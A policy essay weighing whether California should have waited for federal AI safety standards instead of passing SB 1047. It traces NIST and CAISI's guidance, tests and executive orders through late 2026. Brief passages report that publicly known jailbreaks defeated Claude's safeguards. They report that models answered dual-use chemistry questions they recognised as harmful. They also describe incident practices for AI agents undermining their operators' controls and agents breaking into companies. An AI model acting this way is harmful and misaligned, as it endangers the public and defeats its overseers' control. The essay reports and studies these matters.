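The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal Biden's executive order. So by August, people asking California to defer had good reason to know that federal policy might change in less than six months if Donald Trump won in November. Kwon cited the order as progress on 21 August without mentioning the pledge. In September, the business coalition acknowledged that the order might not survive, but argued that California could still act later.

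Repeal would have removed the order's remaining tasks and the basis for the reporting rule. It would not automatically have closed the Institute, canceled its appropriation or ended the AI work that Congress had assigned to NIST. The order's main deadlines had also passed, so NIST had already delivered some of what the order asked for. The unfinished work was more exposed, especially the work on catastrophic risks, because a new administration could drop it without asking Congress. (Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Fortune noted that this did not undo the Institute's creation.)

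There were also good reasons to expect the Institute to survive. Both committees had approved their bills by voice vote, and conservative Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker co-sponsored the Senate bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were cooperating with the Institute, endorsed the House bill, as did Google, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). After the election, policy analyst Dean Ball said in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* that NIST had many fans in both parties. But he had also written that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause, so support for NIST did not guarantee support for the Institute's safety work.

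Some of this support depended on the Institute having no regulatory power. When Obernolte presented H.R. 9497, he stressed that the new center's standards would be voluntary and reflect a consensus among many parties. A body that could block releases would probably have lost some Republican votes and made companies less willing to share their models. But the lack of regulatory power also made the Institute a poor substitute for SB 1047, which would have let the Attorney General sue.

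As part of the Commerce Department, the Institute was also better placed than a California agency to draw on the federal government's secret knowledge about weapons. It could work more easily with the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose staff understand nuclear and biological threats. The Senate bill would have put that cooperation into law for seven years, with agreements to reimburse the cost of the work. If a new president closed the Institute, the laboratories would have kept their expertise, but developers would have lost an organization that could turn some of it into advice they were allowed to read.

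## If the science was immature, did it follow that California should wait?

The tests for dangerous capabilities were weak in September 2024, but that alone did not mean California should wait. The case for waiting also depended on other assumptions, and the bill's opponents mostly left the most important one unstated.

### The argument and its missing premise

Assembled from several of the opponents' letters, the full argument goes roughly like this:

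- Nobody can yet reliably measure how much a frontier model raises the risk of a critical harm.
- A binding rule that comes before such measurements could fix bad practice in law.
- Few people can improve the measurements, and a state law would compete for their time.
- Federal agencies are the best place for this work, partly because they hold classified knowledge about weapons.
- So California should leave the subject to them for now.

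The worry about bad practice is reasonable. Suppose California had required every developer in 2024 to give its model a multiple-choice virology exam and banned the release of any model that scored above 60 percent. Developers could have trained their models to fail the exam, spent less on realistic trials with volunteers, and pointed to the low score in court after an attack. The legislature would have had to pass another law to replace the exam with a better test.

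SB 1047 specified no tests, so it avoided the crudest form of this mistake, but bad practice could still have spread. A court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, so the safest legal strategy might have been to copy them, including any flaws. The state could also have set binding requirements for private auditors, which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) listed among Anthropic's remaining concerns.

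Experts were also scarce, and a biologist who spent a month preparing evidence for a lawsuit could not spend it designing a better test. But a developer that followed the Institute's draft guidelines would have needed much the same experts, so the bill would have added to demand that federal guidance was already creating.

Classified knowledge is a fairly weak reason to wait, because federal agencies can put little of it into a public standard. It is most useful in private testing, and nothing in SB 1047 would have stopped the Institute from testing models under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

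Even if every claim on the list is true, it does not follow that California should have waited. NIST had the same tests that were too weak for California to rely on. If researchers had found a reliable way to measure the danger, California could have used it as easily as Congress. Immature science is therefore a reason for any government to be careful about binding rules, but it does not show that California had something better to defer to. In 2024, the most relevant federal product was draft guidance for developers to set their own limits.

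To justify waiting, opponents also had to assume that the federal bodies would finish their work within an acceptable time and that developers would then be required to follow it. NIST could not impose that requirement, so a legislature would still have had to act, however good NIST's tests became. OpenAI wanted that legislature to be Congress.

Wiener replied on the day of the company's letter. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but doubted that it would. On OpenAI's reasoning, he added, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had no such protection while Congress failed to act. (OpenAI's position later softened. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it still wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems,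 but wrote that building on existing state laws should make a single national regime easier to establish.)

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements both premature and duplicative of federal efforts. If requiring developers to test their models was premature, a federal requirement to do so would have been premature too. The two complaints are consistent only if the federal efforts were voluntary, and a binding California law would not have duplicated voluntary efforts.

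How long a wait is acceptable depends on how quickly the danger grows, and the two sides disagreed sharply about that. In its veto request, CalChamber described the bill's targets as "threats that in no way appear to be imminent". In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, quoting an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and thought such tools had gone "from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

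Neither side could prove its view with the tests available. An opponent who said the science was too young to measure the risk had little basis for also saying the risk was low enough to wait. Supporters had the same problem when they described the danger as near.

### Can a duty of care come before the tests?

Four well-known professors wrote in support of the bill on 7 August, the same day as Lofgren's letter to Wiener. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had done much of the early research behind modern AI, Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig taught law at Harvard. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology".

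They pointed out that the bill did not require a license or government permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess the risks themselves. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for a harm however careful it was. They conceded that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but thought the risks probable and serious enough to justify testing and basic precautions. A duty to take care suits this kind of uncertainty because it requires only what a sensible developer would do with the knowledge available.

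The professors also answered critics who dismissed the dangers as science fiction. They wrote that if the critics were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing those dangers. But a company would pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe ever happened, and it might hold back a harmless product because it could not prove the product was safe. Still, a company confident in its model had little to fear from the largest penalties, which applied only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

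Their comparison with aircraft and medicines is more useful, because drug regulation shows how a legal duty can come before a detailed standard. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to show that their products worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The Food and Drug Administration did not define that phrase in detailed regulations until 1970, but the law gave companies a strong reason to run better trials in the meantime. The comparison has limits, because the drug law had two advantages that SB 1047 lacked. Researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s, so the basic method already existed, and the agency could refuse to approve a drug.

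Opponents doubted that anyone could apply a duty of care to risks this speculative. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out that a third party would do something terrible with it. It also compared developers under the bill to an engine maker held responsible for any dangerous car that someone else built around its engine. Releasing a model could be reasonable despite that uncertainty, because reasonable care has never meant removing every possibility of harm. Car makers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people. The engine comparison also overstates the bill's reach, although the bill's separate ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk left some doubt about whether careful testing would be enough to comply.

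A better objection is that a vague duty can make companies too cautious. A developer that doesn't know how much care is enough may keep its model's weights private even if publishing them would do no harm. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) expected the bill to push developers toward closed models. They also feared that the few large firms it covered would influence the regulators and protect their position. Lofgren's earlier letter cited Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there, although those rules covered much more than safety testing. More mature tests would reduce this excess caution, which is a real reason to wait.

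Some objections had nothing to do with timing. In a joint letter that NetChoice (2024), a trade group of internet companies, published in August, the signatories wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Even excellent tests would not have resolved that objection, so the signatories would have had the same reason to oppose the bill in any later year.

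The argument that a legal duty would help the science mature came from others, not the professors. Gandhi rejected the idea that society should wait for "perfect information about risk" and expected the bill to give developers an incentive to improve safety. Anthropic made the case more carefully. According to Campus Technology's summary, the company thought strict early legislation might be premature, but it wanted developers to invest in safety science and expected that tying safety protocols to liability would push them to do so.

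A developer that may have to defend its conduct in court wants good evidence that it was careful, so it pays for better tests. Its auditors need methods for checking those tests, and competitors have to keep up because a court may compare their conduct with the developer's. Under a purely voluntary system, a company that skips an expensive test saves money and reaches the market sooner.

But a company may also buy the wrong kind of test. If a test finds a danger, lawyers can use the record against the developer, while a weak test that finds nothing looks reassuring. The bill's rules on test records and whistleblowers would probably have helped, but only if the people reading the records could tell a good test from a bad one, so part of the original problem remained.

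Anthropic's July proposal, a "deterrence model" with liability in place of detailed state requirements, was a middle course between acting and waiting. It requires less agreement about tests before any harm occurs. But a company might not be able to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and threatening to make it pay more than it owns adds no deterrence. After the August amendments, which Anthropic (2024) thought had substantially narrowed pre-harm enforcement, the bill was already close to this model.

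### Weighing an early rule against a late one

A small calculation shows what the disagreement about timing depends on. All of the numbers are assumptions, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a frontier model contributes to a $50 billion catastrophe, and that an early law would prevent one in five such catastrophes. The law would then avoid 0.005 × 0.2 × $50 billion = $50 million of expected damage a year. Suppose it also costs $30 million a year in compliance and delayed products, plus a one-time $30 million because some of the bad practices it creates persist after better tests arrive. Finally, suppose a good law replaces it at the end of the waiting period.

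If p is the yearly chance of catastrophe, r the share the law prevents, L the loss, C the yearly cost of the law, K the lasting damage and T the length of the wait in years, acting early is better when:

T × (p × r × L − C) > K

With the numbers above, the early law gains $20 million a year and loses $30 million once, so it is worth having if the wait is longer than 18 months. The table varies the chance of catastrophe and the length of the wait, and holds everything else constant.

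| Assumed yearly chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of acting early, 1-year wait | 2-year wait | 5-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$50 million | −$70 million | −$130 million |
| 0.5% | −$10 million | +$10 million | +$70 million |
| 2% | +$140 million | +$310 million | +$820 million |

The length of the wait changes the result only in the middle row. Extending the wait from one year to five lowers the break-even chance of catastrophe from 0.6 percent a year to 0.36 percent. That change is small compared with the disagreement between people who thought the danger remote and people who thought it probable. The result depends most on how much risk the law would remove, which the immature tests could not measure.

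Whether California should have waited depends on the law's effect as well as on the danger. Wiener often defended SB 1047 by noting that it asked large developers to do what they had already promised. This suggests that the bill would have imposed little burden, but also that it would have been less useful, since a law changes little for a company that would have kept its promise anyway. The benefit would have come from developers that broke their promises or had never made any. If developers would have responded with paperwork and no better safeguards, r would be close to zero, and waiting would be the better choice in every row.

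Opponents could also reject the assumed cost. If the bill had driven developers out of California or ended the release of open models, as Lofgren feared, it might have cost $500 million a year instead of $30 million. Waiting would then be the better choice in every case in the table. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. His reply addresses the fear of relocation better than the fear about open models.

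A bad law does less lasting damage if it is easy to correct. Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override a state law with one of its own, but supporters also described Congress as gridlocked, and gridlock would make an override hard to pass. California's legislature was more likely to fix the law, since it meets every year and had rewritten much of SB 1047 in a few months.

The table understates how much real decisions depend on what ends the wait. The calculation assumes that a good binding law arrives after one, two or five years. If NIST published excellent guidance after one year but no legislature acted on it, the wait would continue. An opponent who expected the Institute's final guidelines by the end of 2024 would also have to count any time between those guidelines and a binding law as part of the delay.

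### What Newsom accepted and what he rejected

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) used some of the same ideas but did not call for California to defer. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He objected to this particular bill and said he was committed to finding another approach, which might include legislation.

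Newsom mentioned the Institute only once, writing that it was "developing guidance on national security risks" and that this was "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The second phrase also appears word for word in Lofgren's letter of 7 August, where she described the kind of AI governance she supported. Newsom's staff may have borrowed it from her or from another letter that used it. The phrase fits the Institute's work poorly, since the Institute's draft guidelines were mostly about how developers should anticipate dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated.

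Newsom did not ask California to wait for the guidance. He listed it among several efforts to inform policymakers, including risk analyses his state agencies were carrying out, and said such efforts had led to more than a dozen AI bills he had just signed. He evidently thought a state could legislate on some AI risks before the federal work was finished.

Newsom's main demand was for evidence. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably a study of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. This differs from Lofgren's request for standardized evaluations, because researchers could study trends well without agreeing on a test for any one model. Newsom did not say what the study would have to find before he would sign a bill, so legislators could not tell from his message when they would have enough evidence.

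He also disliked the use of cost and computing power to decide which models the bill covered. He thought smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, and suggested that regulators might look at a system's actual risks instead. This is a fair criticism, but it fits badly with the claim that the science was immature. A model's training cost is easy to calculate, but judging its actual risk requires tests that did not yet work well. The threshold was partly a way to legislate without those tests, and a law based on measured risk would have needed more from NIST than SB 1047 did.

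The message also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that people can turn a capable general-purpose model to almost any use once it is available, so the time to check it is before release. This reply is persuasive for the bill's critical harms, because someone planning a biological attack will not tell regulators about it. Rules for particular uses work better for hospitals or banks, which regulators can find and inspect.

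The message can be compared with the five grounds that opponents gave for holding back:

| Ground for deferring | Newsom's position | Basis in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | Largely accepted | He wanted empirical evidence first and described solutions to catastrophic risk as "rapidly evolving" |
| Missing guidance | Not adopted | He noted that the Institute was still working on guidance, but did not claim that the bill depended on it |
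| National security | Rejected | He disagreed with people who denied California a role in regulating these risks |
| Duplication or patchwork | Not adopted | He raised neither complaint and thought a "California-only approach" might be warranted |
| Respect for Congress | Rejected | He thought the case for a state law was stronger "absent federal action by Congress" |

Newsom thus agreed that the science was immature, but not that the federal government should take over. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, he convened a state working group of experts after the veto to produce an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. Newsom's decision to convene the group suggests that he did not think the Institute's work would be enough.

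Some supporters did not believe that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. thezvi thought lobbying, fear for the industry or presidential ambition were more likely, and found it implausible that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. The message is not enough to establish his motives. But Newsom rejected in writing OpenAI's argument that frontier models were a federal matter, which he could have adopted if he had only wanted to please the bill's opponents.

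### The reactions

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to write it. This is a weak reply, because Newsom had asked for data and experts can write a bill from informed judgment instead. Wiener made a stronger point when he complained that the governor's office had not offered this criticism while there was still time to change the text.

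He also wrote that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He was nearly right, since the executive order required only that some developers report their test results. He welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them.

Lofgren praised the veto for partly different reasons. In a statement that House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and be "fit for purpose", which was close to Newsom's view. She also repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, which Newsom had just disputed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made both arguments, telling TechTarget that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation" and that Congress,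 not the states, should set the rules.

Lofgren's claim that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" was true in a limited sense, since committees had approved several bills. But TechTarget's *California bill veto might push Congress to act on AI* reported that no AI bill had passed a floor vote in either chamber that year, and that action before the end of Biden's term was unlikely. It added that the two presidential candidates would probably take different approaches. This was all public at the time of the veto, and it cast doubt on the assumption that a binding federal rule would arrive soon.

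Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised this problem in early October when he wrote to Pelosi and other California members of Congress who had opposed the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes him as reminding them that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as an alternative to the state bill.

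Carson asked the members to begin with whistleblower protections, which they had said they supported. According to MacKenzie, Carson argued that restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept AI company employees from telling federal officials about risks. A law that protects an engineer who reports a danger can be written without a benchmark, a risk threshold or a final document from NIST, so the members could not cite immature science as a reason to delay it.

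## What had the federal process delivered by late 2026?

The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had said Congress and the federal agencies were already at work. By early December 2026, a little over two years after the veto, that work had produced more tests and guidance. But the guidelines closest to the bill were apparently still a draft, the main new government tests were classified, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Nobody could have foreseen most of this in September 2024, although it was already clear a new president might change course.

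### The first joint tests and the second draft

Under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Institute worked with its British counterpart to test two models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development before their release. They published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 in December. The Institute also tried publicly known tricks for getting past Claude's safeguards, and in most cases they worked.

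These reports showed that a government body could get a new frontier model early, test it and publish the results. But they mainly compared each model with earlier ones. They did not specify how capable a model would have to be before its developer should hold it back, which SB 1047 would have required developers to decide.

On 15 January 2025, the Institute released its second draft of AI 800-1, the guidelines on preventing misuse. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The new version had three appendices, on chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity, and existing ways to measure misuse risk. It put more stress on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. It also adapted the advice to suit developers of open models, whose future had worried Lofgren.

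The second draft would have helped a developer design its tests, but NIST seems never to have finalized it. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the document as in consultation that December. A note that Werner added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still treated the January 2025 draft as the latest version. The tracker and the blog could have missed a final version, but there is no sign of one since then either.

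In September 2024, NIST's record suggested that the final guidelines might appear within two months or, at the slowest, in late 2025, but both estimates were too early.

### A revoked order and two new names

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025) and five days after the second draft came out. The revocation did not withdraw the draft guidelines. NIST updated its page about them on 4 February and was still inviting comments, but it no longer had a presidential order requiring it to finish them.

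In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as largely the same. It would still test models, write guidance, help industry develop voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with companies.

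Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were among the main concerns of SB 1047. He also told it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This second task made CAISI a less natural source for the technical basis of a binding American law, though its tests could still be good.

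In its second renaming, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434 and reports that, under the Marine Corps' guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI topic page with a new title.

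### New tests and guidance in 2026

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of AI 800-2, a guide to choosing automated benchmark tests for language models, running them and reporting the results. In these tests, a model answers questions or carries out tasks and a computer scores the results, so no volunteers are needed. The guide is useful groundwork, but the Institute had warned in 2024 that these cheap early tests could exaggerate a model's danger.

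NIST launched its own testing program in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described it as providing exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers cannot see the test questions beforehand, they cannot train a model to memorize the answers. It is unclear how much of the program concerns dangerous capabilities.

In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a more relevant test that it had developed with CAISI. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a protein. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

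Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models typically answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent. The models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

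DualChem addresses part of what Lofgren said was missing in 2024, because it gives every model the same questions. But it is the first benchmark from the partnership between the Institute and Scale, and it arrived about 20 months after they announced that partnership in February 2025. It also has no pass mark, and a score of 67 percent does not show how much a novice could do in a real laboratory. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it was up to the government to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

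Also in October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The practices cover cases where AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI developed the document with the NSA and CISA, and that a group within the Institute's old consortium commented on it.

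The practices cover five phases of handling an incident: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut down the unwanted behavior, confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notify the government. MIRI had complained in 2024 that the misuse guidelines barely covered models acting against their developers' wishes, and this document partly fills that gap. It would also have helped developers meet SB 1047's shutdown and incident-reporting duties.

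It says much less about how to find out before release whether a model is likely to behave this way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where a test that checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

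### A classified test for hacking

The largest change came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", a category unrelated to SB 1047's covered models. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

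Even that role was a late addition. A May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trade groups had asked California in 2024 to wait for NIST because it could develop the standards, but by 2026 the government's main new test of frontier models belonged to the NSA, an intelligence agency that does not normally publish its methods.

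The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model met the classified threshold. If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. BGR notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry had pushed for 14.

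The NSA's threshold determined which models the government wanted to see early, but the framework gave developers no public rule about how safe a model must be. The order did not say what should happen if a model turned out to be dangerous, and it expressly ruled out using this process to create a mandatory license or permit. The government also had powers outside the framework. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* mentions export controls that the administration had applied to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

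The order partly follows Newsom's suggestion to judge models by their actual risks, though only for cyberattacks. A drawback is that the threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

The White House met its own deadline for its AI framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it finished the framework by 1 August and planned to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that the framework came only weeks after AI agents broke into real companies.

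The White House did not publish its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had also not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using them. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported still no sign of a publication date. Neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say whether a company had taken part.

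The secrecy also raised the worry that large companies could learn what the government expected while smaller ones could not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. Lofgren and Eshoo had a similar concern about SB 1047 in 2024, when they feared it would let a few large companies influence their regulators.

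The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. It suggested that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could check the assessments in secret, and that NIST could publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Neither change would require the government to reveal its tests.

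### What stopped, and what went on

About a week after Trump signed the June order, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal reprint, reports that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The White House also had CAISI take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

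These details come from unnamed people, but later events support the main point. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the reports had still not resumed on 8 November, three months after the White House finished the framework.

CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, but the Associated Press's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad if it means everything the center produces. CAISI still helped write the incident practices that came out in October, and Scale published the chemistry benchmark the same month. After the June instruction, CAISI also kept testing models internally and sharing its work with other agencies. The public had lost the government's own findings about particular models, and Scale's results filled a little of this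 gap, but only for chemistry.

The same report described a weak organization. CAISI's annual budget was $10 million, equal to the Institute's first-year budget in 2024 and about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices.

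Some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both are guesses about the future, but outsiders could check the first more easily if CAISI were still publishing its results.

### What went well

The federal government could probably test frontier models better in late 2026 than in August 2024. It had started with two signed agreements and no results. By the summer of 2026, it had the NSA's help and existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had at least begun to cooperate with three more companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing, and OpenAI asked for CAISI to be given more resources and responsibilities.

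Companies also took part without a law requiring it. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review under the new framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive" and said that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. This fits what opponents of SB 1047 had said about voluntary cooperation, though it is one company's account of its own review. Companies did not have to disclose whether they took part, so outsiders could not tell which ones had not taken part.

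There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed public test of hacking ability might show attackers which methods work. Developers could also train their models on any questions that became public, which is the reason Fenkell gave for keeping DualChem's questions private. Homeland Security Newswire, which strongly criticized the hidden framework, accepted that the government should protect details that would help attackers, but saw no need to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria.

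On 2 December, the government published a conclusion about AI and cryptography without the details behind it. AI companies had told it that their models had made discoveries that weakened some cryptography now in use. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director assessed the problem with the companies and concluded that it posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems, but they urged industry to upgrade its defenses faster.

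This case supports OpenAI's 2024 argument about federal expertise, since a state attorney general could hardly have made that assessment. But nothing in SB 1047 would have stopped developers from taking their discoveries to the NSA.

### What was available when SB 1047's duties would have begun

The table compares the bill's timetable with what developers or the state could have used on each date. The last row covers early December 2026.

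| Date | What SB 1047 would have started, or required by then | Federal guidance or tests available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Safety protocols, testing before release, reasonable care, incident reports | Final: AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile. Draft: first version of AI 800-1. Examples: joint reports on two models | A limit on acceptable risk; the second AI 800-1 draft, due two weeks later |
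| 1 January 2026 | Annual outside audits, fines tied to computing cost, a state board | The same final documents, plus the second AI 800-1 draft with its chemical, biological and cyber appendices | A final AI 800-1; any known federal method for auditing frontier models; the draft benchmark guide, due later that month |
| 1 January 2027 | First state rules on audits and the computing threshold; first state guidance on preventing critical harms | All of the above, plus the draft benchmark guide, NIST's testing program, the incident practices and the DualChem benchmark | A final AI 800-1; a public pass mark; public access to the classified cyber test |

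On the first date, developers would have had little more guidance than at the time of the veto, although the joint reports would have shown them how a government body ran its tests. They would have had to choose their own methods, as the bill intended. A developer training a model in 2025 could have used the second draft for most of the year. The guidance was better by the second date, but it was mostly useful to developers designing tests, not to auditors checking them.

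The federal bodies' record looks best at the third date. By then, California would have had to write its own guidance consistent with their published work. State officials could have drawn on the incident practices and the new benchmark, but they could not have made their rules consistent with a classified NSA test they were unable to read.

This comparison assumes that federal work would have gone the same way if Newsom had signed the bill, but developers that needed to defend their tests in California might have pressed NIST to finish the misuse guidelines, or the Trump administration might have resisted publishing anything that gave a state law more force.

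Outside audits would also have come earlier under SB 1047. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to check whether they are keeping the accord. The Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the promises.

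### Congress and the attempts to override state law

The 2024 letters asked California to hold back voluntarily. Over the next two years, Congress and the White House tried several times to force states to hold back.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

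In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these later attempts was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that neither the president nor the commission could override state law without Congress.

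Congress came closer to a frontier AI law in the summer of 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had sponsored the 2024 House bill on the Institute, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI the legal basis it still lacked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers, including California's SB 53.

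The draft would have gone well beyond the 2024 federal bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by organizations that CAISI licensed. SB 1047 would have imposed similar duties. But some conservatives opposed overriding the states, which Representative Chip Roy of Texas called a "non-starter".

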